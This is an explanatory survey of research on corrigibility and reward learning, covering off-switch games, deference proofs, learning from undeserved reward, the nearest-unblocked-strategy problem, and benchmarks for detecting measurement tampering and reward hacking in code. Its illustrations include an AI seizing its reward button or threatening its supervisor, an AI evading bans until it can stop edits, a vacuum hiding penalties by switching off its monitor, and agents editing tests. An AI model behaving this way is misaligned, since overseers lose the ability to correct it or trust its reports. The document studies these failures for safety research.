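This threshold is much lower than the 10% in the table for a robot that is also 90% sure, because the stakes are different. On average, a bad booking leaves Alice only 5 worse off, while cancelling a good one leaves her 45 worse off.

Good's theorem guarantees that Rob will still be willing to hear Alice's answer, but not that he will defer to it. A robot that defers has to do what the human decides, whereas one that only learns from her answer can overrule her. With e at 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than 40, while listening and then choosing freely is worth exactly 40, because Rob will book no matter what she says.

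It could be reasonable for Rob to overrule Alice about a hotel, but Neth is more worried about a robot with a strange prior whose plan to stop climate change would turn the sky permanently orange. The off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to specify people's goals correctly. If people sometimes send misleading signals, designers have to specify the robot's prior well instead, which may be just as hard. Proofs that a robot will defer therefore need either strong assumptions, which real systems may violate, or weak ones, which prove little. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already shown that human error weakens deference, so Neth's more original contribution is to treat the willingness to learn and the willingness to obey as separate.

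A human who is perfectly rational and honest may still lack information that the robot has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that writes code to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version its code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

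| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs code for the old version without asking and asks only about code for the new one, where a mistake is more serious. If the assistant could tell the user which code it had written, it could always ask, and the average would rise to 2.

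Garber and colleagues proved that an assistant can always defer without loss to a human who knows everything it knows. When the human knows only some of it, giving them more information can make the assistant defer less often, and so can letting the two exchange a limited amount of information. Even then, the pair's results are at least as good when the human is better informed.

### People who can't rank their options

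The off-switch game assumes that the human has a single utility function, so any two options are either equally good or one is better than the other. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that this assumption can weaken the robot's deference.

Suppose a training system repeatedly forces someone to choose between two replies to a grieving friend, one kinder and one more candid. They value both qualities and have no fixed rate for trading one against the other, so they may pick the kinder reply seven times out of ten and the more candid one the other three. A robot that assumes they have a single ranking will treat those three choices as mistakes. If it concludes that they err 30% of the time, then in the worked example it will stop waiting for them once it is more than 70% sure its action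 is right.

Benavoli and colleagues distinguish this from being unable to tell two similar options apart. If the options are nearly equal, a wrong choice does little harm. With incomparable options, each may be much better than the other in some respect, and the person hasn't made a mistake. They propose letting people say that neither option is better, and having the robot learn several utility functions instead of one. The robot can then recognise a conflict between two things the person values without losing confidence in their judgement. This seems like the right way to interpret the evidence, but someone still has to decide which reply to send.

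The same paper tests how much a robot's uncertainty matters when it learns from data. In 1,000 simulations, a robot saw 30 error-prone comparisons and then decided whether to act, do nothing or defer. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the person's preferences, as a standard neural network does, never deferred. Three others that represented their uncertainty in different ways all sometimes deferred, and even a rough approximation of the uncertainty led to similar decisions. Benavoli and colleagues also proved that if communication has any downside, however small, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational person.

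### Deference as a separate goal

All these difficulties arise because the robot defers only when it expects better results from doing so. Designers could instead make deference something the robot values for its own sake. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi, takes this approach. "Corrigible" describes an agent that lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi's agent adds up five separate scores, in descending order of weight:

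1. waiting for the human's decision
2. keeping the off switch working
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding irreversible effects
5. doing its task

The weights are far enough apart that a high task score can never justify acting without permission. Suppose the task score always lies between −10 and 10 and has a weight of 1, while waiting has a weight of 43, truthfulness 22 and avoiding irreversible effects 21. Waiting scores 1 and acting without permission scores −1, so waiting is worth 2 × 43 = 86 points more. Acting could gain the agent at most 2 × 22 + 21 + 20 = 85 points on truthfulness, irreversible effects and the task combined. Waiting doesn't interfere with the switch, so acting can't improve the switch score either, and the agent waits.

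This holds no matter how confident the agent is or how often the human errs. When the agent is 99% confident and the human errs 30% of the time, waiting lowers the expected task score from 9.8 to 6.9, but the agent still waits. Fully updated deference is no longer a problem, because the reason to defer doesn't depend on what the agent still has to learn. But the agent also defers when it shouldn't. A car built this way would obey the toddler, and a robot that found water near a power strip would wait for its owner to answer even if the owner was away.

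Nayebi proves that an agent can be corrigible or beneficial without being both. Proving that this agent does no harm on average requires assuming that the human switches it off whenever its action is expected to be worse than stopping, and that stopping does no harm on average. Both assumptions are doubtful in an emergency.

The agent also has to learn its five scores. Nayebi shows that the chance of a violation is at most proportional to the errors in the scores and in the agent's planning, and that wider gaps between the weights reduce it. In the example above, the gap is only 86 to 85, so a small error could reverse it. Tests of truthfulness and side effects work for short conversations, but Nayebi acknowledges that extending them to agents that use tools for hours will take much more data. Designers therefore still have to worry about misleading reward, in the scores for honesty and obedience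 as well as the score for the task.

Benavoli and colleagues go further than Nayebi and give a shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no amount of task value can outweigh it. Nayebi's finite weights are enough only because the task score is bounded. If the score could reach 1,000, a weight of 43 would no longer keep the agent waiting. Benavoli and colleagues also want the agent to prefer being off exactly when the human has said so, because an agent that always preferred to be off would try to get someone to press the button, and one that always preferred to be on would try to stop them.

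*The Oversight Game* also doesn't rely on uncertainty about preferences. It models when to use human oversight, given that people can check only some of what an agent does, and doesn't require the agent to work out what people want.

### A human who can't get the message across

Lazarski and Fisac show that a robot that infers the goal can be impossible to correct, even if the right goal is among its hypotheses and the human never makes a mistake. In their example, a human and a robot take turns adding one block each to a stack of two. The human wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top.

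An ordinary goal-inferring robot assumes that the human acts as if working alone. Someone who wanted the wide shape would certainly place a block at the side. Someone who wanted the tall shape could start with either block, so they would place one at the side half the time. If the robot's prior for the wide shape is b and the human places a block at the side, its posterior is

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

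With b = 0.2, the posterior is only one-third, so the robot still expects the tall shape and puts its block on top. If the human instead puts a block on top, the robot is certain they want the tall shape and completes it. The human gets the tall shape whatever they do. This happens whenever b is below one-third, and believing the human is perfectly rational doesn't help the robot.

To fix this, Lazarski and Fisac propose a robot that assumes the human places each block with the robot's response in mind. Someone who wanted the tall shape would put a block on top, because the robot is then least likely to misunderstand. So when the human puts a block at the side, the robot infers that they want the wide shape. It places its own block at the side too, and the human gets the shape they wanted. This works for any prior that doesn't rule out either shape, and the robot can compute its response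 quickly.

Lazarski and Fisac prove that the resulting pair of strategies is the best possible in games where every goal has its own signal and signaling doesn't reduce the human's reward. They leave games in which one action could signal several goals to future work. The proof also takes the limit as the human becomes perfectly rational, and the less likely the robot thinks a goal is, the more consistent the human may have to be. If the robot starts by giving a goal zero probability, that probability never rises, so the method doesn't help with the dangerous version of fully updated deference.

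It also matters whether people choose their actions as signals. Suppose the tall shape is right 80% of the time, and the human places blocks as if working alone. The ordinary robot always builds the tall shape, so it is wrong 20% of the time. The new robot misreads half of the people who want the tall shape, so it is wrong 40% of the time. Lazarski and Fisac argue that the new robot is still easier to control, because a person who understands how it interprets their actions can get either shape.

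## A six-month deadline and training on examples of undeserved reward

A robot that infers its goal from people needs a model of how they behave, and nobody yet knows how to build one that is reliable enough. In *Emergency learning*, Stuart Armstrong asks what to try if superintelligent AI were six months away and nobody had found a better idea. Designers would then have to use a method before they knew whether it worked.

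Armstrong's example is an AI that should move a strawberry safely onto a plate. A person watches it and rewards it by pressing a button. Because the reward depends on the button, not the strawberry, a superintelligent reward maximiser would try to take control of the button or the person. Armstrong suggests using examples of rewards the AI didn't deserve to teach it what the reward should have been.

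### Five kinds of training material

1. **Ordinary examples.** The AI succeeds or fails while staying in its room, and a sober, rested supervisor rewards it accordingly.
2. **Doubtful rewards.** The supervisor was drunk, pressed the button by accident or was hurrying to finish a shift. The designers score each reward from −1 to 1, where 1 means it was legitimate, 0 means it was random, and −1 means it should count against the behaviour.
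3. **Extreme cases.** The AI gets the supervisor drunk, say, or plays a tape that convinces them the room is haunted. It receives the reward, but the designers label the example negative.
4. **Hypothetical cases.** The designers describe things they can't safely stage, such as the AI killing the supervisor, and label these negative too.
5. **Known properties of good and bad behaviour.** For example, if a plan would earn the reward whatever the task was, it probably works by manipulating the supervisor.

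Letting a superintelligent AI act out the examples may be too dangerous. In that case, a weaker version would act them out, and the stronger one would learn from the records.

A small, invented set of examples shows how this could work.

| Example | Strawberry on plate? | What the AI did to the supervisor | Button pressed? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Nothing | Yes | 1 |
| B | No | Nothing | No | −1 |
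| C | No | Nothing, but the supervisor's hand slipped | Yes | 0 |
| D | No | Got them drunk | Yes | −1 |
| E | No | Frightened them with a tape | Yes | −1 |
| F (hypothetical) | Yes | Threatened them | Yes | −1 |

The learner can reject the rule "a pressed button is good" because C, D, E and F all have low labels despite the button press. It can reject "a strawberry on the plate is good" only because of F. Without F, the table would contain no evidence against moving the strawberry and also threatening the supervisor.

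At least two rules still fit. Both require the AI to put the strawberry on the plate, but the first also requires it to leave the supervisor alone, while the second only forbids getting the supervisor drunk, frightening them or threatening them. Only the first forbids bribery. A learner that prefers simple rules would choose the first and reject bribery without having seen an example of it, but it would also refuse to ask the supervisor which plate to use. The fifth kind of material helps here too, because a bribe would earn the reward for any task.

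The supervisor is the only person in the table, so the table can't show whether the AI is allowed to knock over a cleaner on its way to the plate. Alice's map has the same gap, since it leaves out the lava.

The rule that behaviour is good if the designers would give it a high label also fits every row. An AI that learned this rule would have a reason to manipulate the designers instead of the supervisor. Adding examples doesn't help, because the designers label those as well. Cohen's box agent had the same problem with its camera.

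### Blocking one plan at a time

Designers could instead tell the AI to maximise reward and give it a list of forbidden behaviours. The likely problem, described in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, is that when designers forbid an AI's best plan, its next-best plan is often a close variant that the ban doesn't cover.

In Arbital's example, an AI whose goal is to make people happy plans to give them heroin. Its programmers add a penalty of 100 points for this, so it considers cocaine. They penalise every drug on the official list, and it starts searching for a new one. Later it considers paying people to administer the heroin, then advertising heroin so that people take it voluntarily. After several more patches it goes back to helping people take out the rubbish, and the problem seems to be solved. But once it is capable enough to stop anyone from editing it, it considers altering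 people's brains to produce natural opiates.

Suppose the AI values the heroin plan at 95, the cocaine plan at 94 and telling jokes at 20. The penalty lowers the heroin plan's value to −5, so the cocaine plan now has the highest value. The AI will tell jokes only after the programmers have found and penalised every plan worth more than 20.

According to Arbital, this problem should arise when three conditions hold: the AI searches for plans that achieve a goal, there are too many similar plans for anyone to list, and the designers can't define exactly what they value. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square works because designers can check every other square. A chess program has far more possible moves, but its designers can define winning exactly, so they don't need to keep patching its goal.

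A commenter on Armstrong's companion post, *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, gives an old example of something similar. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko played a naval wargame, and several times, when a rule change blocked its strategy, it found another one close to it.

Paul Christiano replied to an Arbital article that sensible developers wouldn't build an AI that maximises a stated goal minus a list of penalties, because that approach "looks totally doomed". He sees the problem as a reason to choose a different design. The article's author suspects that the alternatives, including agents that seek approval for their actions, would also end up searching a huge range of options for the best one.

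### Black cats and white cats

Armstrong proposes that the AI learn a general rule from the forbidden cases. In the companion post, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its designers tell it not to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and later a red one. A robot that avoids only the colours on its list has overfitted, meaning it has learned the details of its examples but missed what they have in common. It should have learned not to break any vases. Armstrong hopes an AI could generalise much further, and infer from rules about vases, cats and paintings that it shouldn't imprison small children.

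One commenter thinks neural networks are well suited to this, because they tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another points out that this helps only when the intended rule is the simpler one. "Reward comes from people pressing the button" is also very simple. The table of examples refutes that rule, but not the equally simple rule about the designers' labels. Armstrong later wrote in the comments that he no longer really agreed with the companion post.

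A third commenter finds the vase example unrealistic, since a child who is scolded for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that other vases may be broken. But the child already knows a lot about what matters to shopkeepers. Current language models have learned much of this too, and would probably infer the rule from one example. The difficulty, as Dragan pointed out about a house of cards, is making a system act on what it has learned.

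Armstrong acknowledges that treating the problem as overfitting solves only part of it. For example, it's unclear how an AI that has seen only black cats should classify a white one. Armstrong pictures all possible behaviour as a many-dimensional space, with good behaviour in one compact region. The designers can't imagine most of the ways an AI could misbehave, so their negative examples vary in only a few dimensions and don't surround this region.

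For instance, suppose 100 yes-or-no features describe any behaviour, but the designers' examples differ in only ten of them. Even if the designers labelled all 1,024 combinations of those ten, the learner would have no direct evidence about the other 90. Arbital makes a similar point with the word "poisonous", which sounds simple but covers a very complicated set of molecules. According to Arbital, human-labelled examples probably wouldn't cover every dimension that matters.

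Armstrong proposes telling the learner about the gap. The designers know that their examples cover few dimensions and that a weaker AI produced some of them, and a learning method could take both facts into account. Armstrong writes that there may be no good method for this, but there is "probably a best method". One cautious option would be to reject anything that differs from the good examples in an unfamiliar way. Arbital similarly recommends an AI that chooses only from kinds of plan that people have approved. Such an AI would be safer, but it would also reject good plans that nobody had thought of.

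### Unusual actions and unusual situations

Armstrong thinks the method is much better at preventing unusual actions than at guiding an AI in unusual situations. It is meant to stop an AI from taking over the world, but it wouldn't tell the AI how to run the world if it did take over. People can produce many examples of an AI not taking over, but they have little idea what running the world well would look like.

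The difference comes from what else the AI can do. In its usual room, an AI that considers drugging the supervisor can also move the strawberry normally. The learner only has to notice that drugging is unlike the good examples and fall back on familiar behaviour. If the room catches fire, every option is unfamiliar, including carrying on with the strawberry while the supervisor is in danger. A learner that rejects whatever looks unfamiliar would reject every option, and its examples give it little basis for ranking them. So a method designed to meet a deadline is little help to an AI that has to act without a trustworthy reward.

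### Other ways to spend the six months

One commenter on *Emergency learning* rejects Armstrong's starting point because of Turner's argument that reward training doesn't generally produce an agent that wants reward. If Turner is right, there is less reason to expect the AI to seize the button, but the negative examples could still be useful. If an AI happens to frighten the supervisor into pressing the button, ordinary training will make it more likely to do so again, whatever it wants. Labeling this behavior as negative could prevent that.

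Another commenter proposed training an AI to imitate people and having it produce years' worth of safety research in a fraction of the time. The AI could learn to predict the next letter a human researcher would type. Armstrong had been considering a more limited version in which the AI only chooses from answers people have already written. The commenter objected that this restriction would make the AI much less useful for hard problems.

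Armstrong also saw a danger in asking an imitator for answers that are both correct and human-sounding. A very large set of possible answers may include one that people would usually give only as part of a dangerous message. He thought the method could work if the AI first found the best answer and then separately wrote it up as a person would. One advantage for designers with a deadline is that human writing is plentiful, while examples of AI misbehaviour are not. However, the research must arrive in time for people to check and use it.

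A third suggestion is to use the deadline to organise people. If everyone believed in the deadline, governments or funders might put perhaps 10,000 programmers in small, isolated, supervised teams, then slow down or speed up each team as results came in. The commenter notes that this would depend on the cause of the deadline. If the necessary ideas had already spread widely, supervising the chosen teams wouldn't control everyone else. The plan would give the designers more options, but they would still need a way to recognise undeserved reward.

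### Telling a real success from a fake one

The proposal depends on a learner recognising kinds of undeserved reward that it hasn't seen before. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built an early test of this, with four datasets, in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. In the simplest dataset, a short computer program places a diamond in a vault, and then a robber and a protector each do something to the vault. Three measurements check the shine and hardness of what is in the vault, and the vault's printed list of contents. A success is real if all three checks pass and the diamond is still there, and fake if they pass although it is gone. For example, an equally hard rock may be in its place while altered code reports the wrong shine and contents.

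The detector learns from 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. About 10% of the untrusted programs are fake successes and 40% are real ones, but the detector gets no labels for them. It therefore has less help than Armstrong's learner, which gets labelled examples of cheating.

The most successful technique used failed attempts at tampering. If two checks pass and the third fails, someone may have tried to fool all three. Roger and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, to distinguish examples with these mixed results from trusted examples. They hoped it would also detect successful tampering.

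They scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random real success above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The probe scored about 0.95 on the diamonds and about 0.86 on a set of stories in which an AI has to make a profit and may deceive its auditors instead.

Developers already have to decide whether code that passes its tests is actually correct, and the results were worse on the dataset closest to this problem. No technique beat the simplest baselines there. Roger and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difficulty of the task, since even a relatively large code model predicted the test results poorly and did poorly when trained on the true answers. That dataset also had no failed tampering for a detector to learn from.

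*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the white-cat problem. Its method, ACE, trains two classifiers to give the right answers on the trusted examples but disagree on some of the others. If every labelled cat is black, one classifier might learn "black" and the other "cat-shaped", and they would then disagree about a white cat.

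For the diamonds, one classifier should learn whether the measurements pass and the other whether the diamond is there. ACE gives each untrusted program a disagreement score:

P₁(measurements pass) × P₂(diamond is gone)

where P₁ and P₂ are the two classifiers' probabilities. If these are 0.9 and 0.6 for one program and 0.9 and 0.1 for another, the scores are 0.54 and 0.09. ACE selects the programs with the highest scores, say the top ten out of 100, and trains the classifiers to disagree about them more confidently. As training continues, a slight initial difference between the classifiers can grow into two distinct rules.

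Daniels and colleagues also repeated the 2023 probe, which now scored 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories. They suspect that small differences in training explain the improvement. ACE came within 0.01 of the probe on the diamonds. On the stories it did worse than the probe but much better than the simple baselines. ACE used no measurements from the untrusted examples, so it might work against an AI that is careful enough never to leave a failed attempt behind.

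One weakness of ACE is that designers have to guess the smallest share of examples on which the classifiers should disagree. If they guess too high, ACE forces the classifiers to disagree about genuine successes. In these tests the guess was 10%, about the true share of fakes. The classifiers may also disagree about something irrelevant. Finally, ACE needs some white cats among its unlabelled examples, and designers may not have any if the AI's first serious deception is unlike anything before it.

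Both studies used fixed datasets, in which nobody was trying to evade the detector. Roger and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which is serious because the agent in Uesato's apple world learned to evade its detector.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested other detectors, which look for training signals that produce unusual activity inside a model. These detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks, and the researchers concluded that high-stakes uses would probably need better methods.

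*Alignment Tampering* (2026) studied models that exploit training on human preferences to strengthen their own biases. Its detector samples 512 responses to a prompt and checks whether they fall into distinct groups, which may mean that the prompt triggers tampering. With a precision of 0.44 and a recall of 0.56, it would catch 56 of every 100 prompts that trigger tampering and raise about 71 false alarms. This could help people decide what to inspect, but an AI trained on these labels would often be trained on incorrect ones.

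### Asking a language model to judge

A capable language model might recognise undeserved reward without special training. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian tested this in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), using 517 records of coding sessions, 249 of them honest. The rest contained 54 kinds of cheating, such as changing a test or extending a time limit instead of making the code faster. An AI system wrote the sessions, and three software engineers checked them.

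The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged one session at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Both missed cheating and false alarms lower the score. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms when it judged sessions one at a time, but it missed so much cheating that it scored below GPT-5.2. Its score rose by 34 percentage points when it saw ten sessions together. These were leading models in January 2026, and newer ones may do better.

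Comparison helped most when the majority of sessions were honest, which supports Armstrong's decision to include ordinary examples alongside the bad ones. But someone checking an AI's plan in an emergency may have nothing similar to compare it with.

The models were fairly good at identifying mechanical cheating, such as edited tests. They were much worse when they had to understand the purpose of the work, for example to notice that an agent had misused a tool or exploited leaked information. The human reviewers did well on both kinds of cheating. The models also tended to excuse cheating if the user in the session had accepted the result. This mistake is particularly bad for Armstrong's purposes, because the method is meant to teach an AI that a satisfied supervisor may have been fooled.

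Developers can avoid relying on a judge by planting opportunities to cheat, so that a program can check automatically whether an agent used them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) does this in text-based games. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) extends the approach to 89 realistic coding tasks and provides 2,225 records of agents attempting them. This approach could supply large numbers of reliable labels for Armstrong's third kind of material. But the labels would cover only the opportunities that developers had thought to plant, so they wouldn't fill in the missing dimensions.

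### Does training on the examples work?

A learner with accurate labels may still behave badly. Wang (2026) describes Countdown-Code, a test in which a model can either solve a mathematical puzzle or alter the program that checks its answer. Because the puzzle has a definite solution, researchers can measure the observed and true reward separately. Models fine-tuned to imitate example solutions learned to cheat even when only a small fraction of the examples involved cheating. Armstrong's training material would contain a great deal of cheating. The negative labels are meant to make the AI avoid it, but if designers used those labels incorrectly, the AI could learn the tricks they wanted to prevent.

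Training can also fail when the labels are correct. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues had a model answer one prompt, then trained it on those answers with a different prompt. The model became more likely to cheat, even though every training outcome was labeled correctly. Half of the answers' reasoning passages mentioned the test cases, and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. The cheating may have increased because the model learned from this reasoning as well as from the outcomes.

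The strawberry example has the same weakness. An AI could put the strawberry on the plate and earn a deserved label of 1 while reasoning only about how to get the button pressed. To discourage this, the designers would have to judge how the AI chose its plan as well as what it did.

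## An agent that cannot see its reward but can ask for help

The strawberry examples teach an AI about rewards it received but didn't deserve. Sometimes an agent receives no reward at all. If its supervisor goes home, the agent's task stays the same, and the supervisor would give the same rewards if they were there. The agent's actions matter as much as before, but it gets no feedback on how well it is doing.

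### Reading a blank as zero

Counting a missing reward as 0 is the simplest approach, but it can lead an agent to hide its penalties. Suppose a vacuum cleaner gets a reward of 1 for returning to its dock and −10 for knocking over a vase. It always knocks over the vase on the short route, and the long route is clear. The vacuum can turn its owner's rating app on or off, and it sees no reward while the app is off. If it counts the missing reward as 0, its best plan is to turn the app off, take the short route, and turn the app back on at the dock. It then counts a total reward of 1, sooner than it would by the long route, but its true reward is −9.

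Ignoring missing ratings doesn't work either. If the vacuum treats "app off" as a separate situation and learns only when a rating arrives, it never learns how to behave with the app off. It needs to judge how good an action is separately from whether anyone is rating it. Then, once it has seen the rating for breaking a vase, it can apply that rating whether or not the app is on.

### Rewards that need an experiment

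Some goals concern things an agent can't perceive directly. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Vanessa Kosoy works out when an agent can still learn to pursue them. In one example, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can see which metal each ball is made of, but it doesn't know which metal is heavier, so it can't tell whether it is sorting correctly. It can find out by weighing one of each.

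Suppose each correctly sorted ball is worth 1, and weighing takes as long as sorting two balls. With time for 100 balls, a robot that guesses gets all of them right or all of them wrong, for an average of 50. A robot that weighs first gets 98. Guessing is better only if there is time for fewer than four balls.

Experiments cannot help the agent if two states of the world have different rewards but look the same however it acts. Kosoy compares this to Alice, the malaria donor, caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence makes no observable difference. To exclude such goals, Kosoy defines a state by its observable consequences, meaning the probabilities of everything the agent might see under each way of acting. Two states with the same consequences count as one state, so they must have the same reward. The reward must also vary continuously, and a state equivalent to a 50–50 lottery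 between two others must have the average of their rewards.

Kosoy proves that for every reward function of this kind, there is an experiment that is certain to end and whose result, on average, equals the reward of the state it started in, though the experiment may destroy what it measures. In another example, an agent uses levers to shape scrap metal inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to look inside, but opening it makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the shape. The agent has to learn from occasional looks and then leave the shutter closed.

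Kosoy also proves a bound on the regret of an agent that alternates between ordinary work and these experiments. The bound accounts for the time the experiments take, but it assumes that no mistake is permanent, which an agent in an emergency can't rely on.

### Rewards that someone sometimes reports

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that see their rewards only some of the time. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The monitored version, which Parisi and others proposed a year earlier, adds a monitor that determines whether the agent sees its reward.

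The monitor has its own states, such as "app on", and the agent can affect them. At each step, the world produces a true reward Rᴱ. The monitor either shows it to the agent or returns a blank, written ⊥. The monitor also has a reward of its own, Rᴹ, which is often a cost for using it. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ (Rᴱₜ + Rᴹₜ)

even though it sees only some of the Rᴱ terms. Kazemipour and colleagues assume that the monitor never shows a false reward, so the model covers an absent owner but not the short-circuited sensor in the shower.

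The agent may have to take a suboptimal action to learn which actions are best. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), pressing a button makes rewards visible but brings a penalty at every step. The best policy is to go straight to the goal without pressing the button, but the agent has to press it at least once to discover this.

If each reward is visible to the agent under some circumstances, the agent can eventually learn the best policy. If even one reward is never visible, no method can guarantee this, because the agent can't tell apart worlds that differ only in that reward. In the extreme case, any policy could be the best one, as in a world where the agent never sees any reward. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls such cases "hopeless".

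For the cases in between, Kazemipour and colleagues use worst-case planning, as the delivery robot did at the lava. Their agent assumes that any reward it can never see is as low as possible. If one path leads to gold bars, another to a snake, and a third to something it can never observe, it takes the gold, even if the third path leads to a treasure chest worth more.

An agent that assumes the worst too early will never find out which rewards it could have seen. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore divide its time between two kinds of episode. In one, it pursues reward, with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried and the lowest possible value for any reward it has never seen. In the other, its only aim is to see rewards for the first time. After n failed attempts to see a reward, it takes the chance of seeing it on the next attempt to be at most

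1 − exp(−c/n)

where c sets how persistent it is. With c = 3, this limit is 95% after one failure, about 10% after 30 and about 1% after 300, so the agent gradually gives up.

Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent's policy is within ε of the best worst-case policy at all but a limited number of steps. Leaving out logarithmic factors, that number grows in proportion to

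|S| |A| H / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the longest episode, and ρ is the smallest chance of seeing any reward that can be seen at all. If ρ falls from 100% to 5%, the bound becomes 20 times larger. They show in a simpler setting that this dependence on ρ is essentially unavoidable. The bound guarantees that learning doesn't take forever, but it says little about how long learning takes in practice. At γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁵ alone is 10 billion.

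The main experiment used a small grid with a treasure chest worth 1, gold bars worth 0.1 and a snake worth −10. Some squares also carried a penalty of 10 that the agent could never see. A button switched the monitor on, with a penalty of 0.2 per step. In the harder version, the monitor showed a reward only 5% of the time while on. Over 30 runs, the new agent learned to reach the chest while avoiding both the snake and the hidden penalties. Given the monitor's rules in advance, it needed 30% fewer steps. The earlier algorithm from *Beyond Optimism* kept moving onto the squares with hidden penalties, because it started with random estimates of their value and never observed a reward that would correct them. The new agent did significantly better in 43 of 48 test environments and about as well in the other five.

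The experiment's setup favours a pessimistic agent, because the hidden squares were exactly as bad as the agent assumed. Kazemipour and colleagues note that the earlier algorithm would eventually learn the cautious policy if it started with low estimates, so the assumption about unseen rewards matters more here than the rest of the method.

Their agent counts visits to each state, which is impossible when there are too many states to list. A neural network can instead estimate unseen rewards from similar states, but it may generalise too far. In a later version of the paper on generalisation, Mohammedalamen calls this overgeneralisation and reduces it by having the agent act cautiously where its reward estimates are uncertain.

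### Act, pause or ask

Assuming the worst about an unseen reward helps only if the agent has a tolerable alternative. Suppose the vacuum finds water spreading across the floor while its ratings are off. It could push a towel against the leak, which is worth +10 with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 the towel drags a live cable into the water, which is worth −100. The vacuum could also pause, or message its owner, who knows where the cable runs. Sending the message subtracts 2 from the reward, and waiting for the answer subtracts a further amount, D.

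If pausing does no harm, it is worth 0. Acting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. If the vacuum asks, the owner approves the plan only when it is good, so asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 2 − D = 7 − D. The vacuum should ask if D is below 7 and pause otherwise.

Now suppose the water will ruin the floor if nobody stops it, so pausing is worth −20. Acting is still worth −1. Asking is worth less than before, because one time in ten the owner will reject the plan and the floor will be ruined:

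0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 − 2 − D = 5 − D

| Cost of delay, D | Best choice if pausing is worth 0 | Best choice if pausing is worth −20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ask (4) | Ask (2) |
| 6.5 | Ask (0.5) | Act (−1) |
| 10 | Pause (0) | Act (−1) |

Stopping is not always the safe choice. Once D exceeds 6, the vacuum should push the towel against the leak, even though this has a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

As in the off-switch game, a worst-case planner would pause without asking, because its worst outcomes are −100 for acting, −20 for pausing and −22 − D for asking.

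### Handing over to an advisor

The vacuum in the calculation knows its probabilities and payoffs. An agent that has to learn them can make permanent mistakes. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) calls a state a trap if entering it permanently lowers the reward the agent can get. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 1 per step and the other breaks the machine, so that the reward is 0 from then on. An agent that doesn't know which lever is which can't be sure of avoiding the trap. Many standard learning algorithms explore at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter.

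Kosoy's agent can hand any decision to an advisor, who takes an action on its behalf while it watches. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the advisor behaves. It regularly picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and plans as if that hypothesis were true. Before taking an action, it checks whether the advisor would have some chance of taking the same action in that state under every remaining hypothesis. If not, it hands the decision to the advisor.

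For example, suppose that under one hypothesis the left lever is safe and the advisor always pulls it, while under the other the right lever is safe and the advisor always pulls that one. An agent that wants to pull the left lever has to delegate, because under the second hypothesis the advisor would never pull it. When the advisor pulls the left lever, that rules out the second hypothesis, and the agent can pull the lever itself from then on.

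The agent also drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, η. Otherwise, one far-fetched hypothesis could keep it asking for help forever. The risk of dropping the true hypothesis is at most about η times the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses and a threshold of 0.001, the risk is at most about 1%.

Kosoy's theorem assumes that the true hypothesis is on the list, and that the advisor never enters a trap and takes the best action with at least some small probability. Under these assumptions, the agent's average regret approaches zero as it plans further ahead. If its planning horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on average regret becomes ten times smaller, and the number of delegations grows only about tenfold. The agent doesn't need to ask forever because each delegation is expected to give it some information about which hypothesis is true, and there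 is only a limited amount to learn.

The advisor can be much less capable than the agent eventually becomes. An advisor who avoids traps but otherwise acts almost at random is enough, so an agent that always delegated might earn very little. But the bound on regret includes a factor of the number of hypotheses to the power of 1.5, which is a billion for a million hypotheses.

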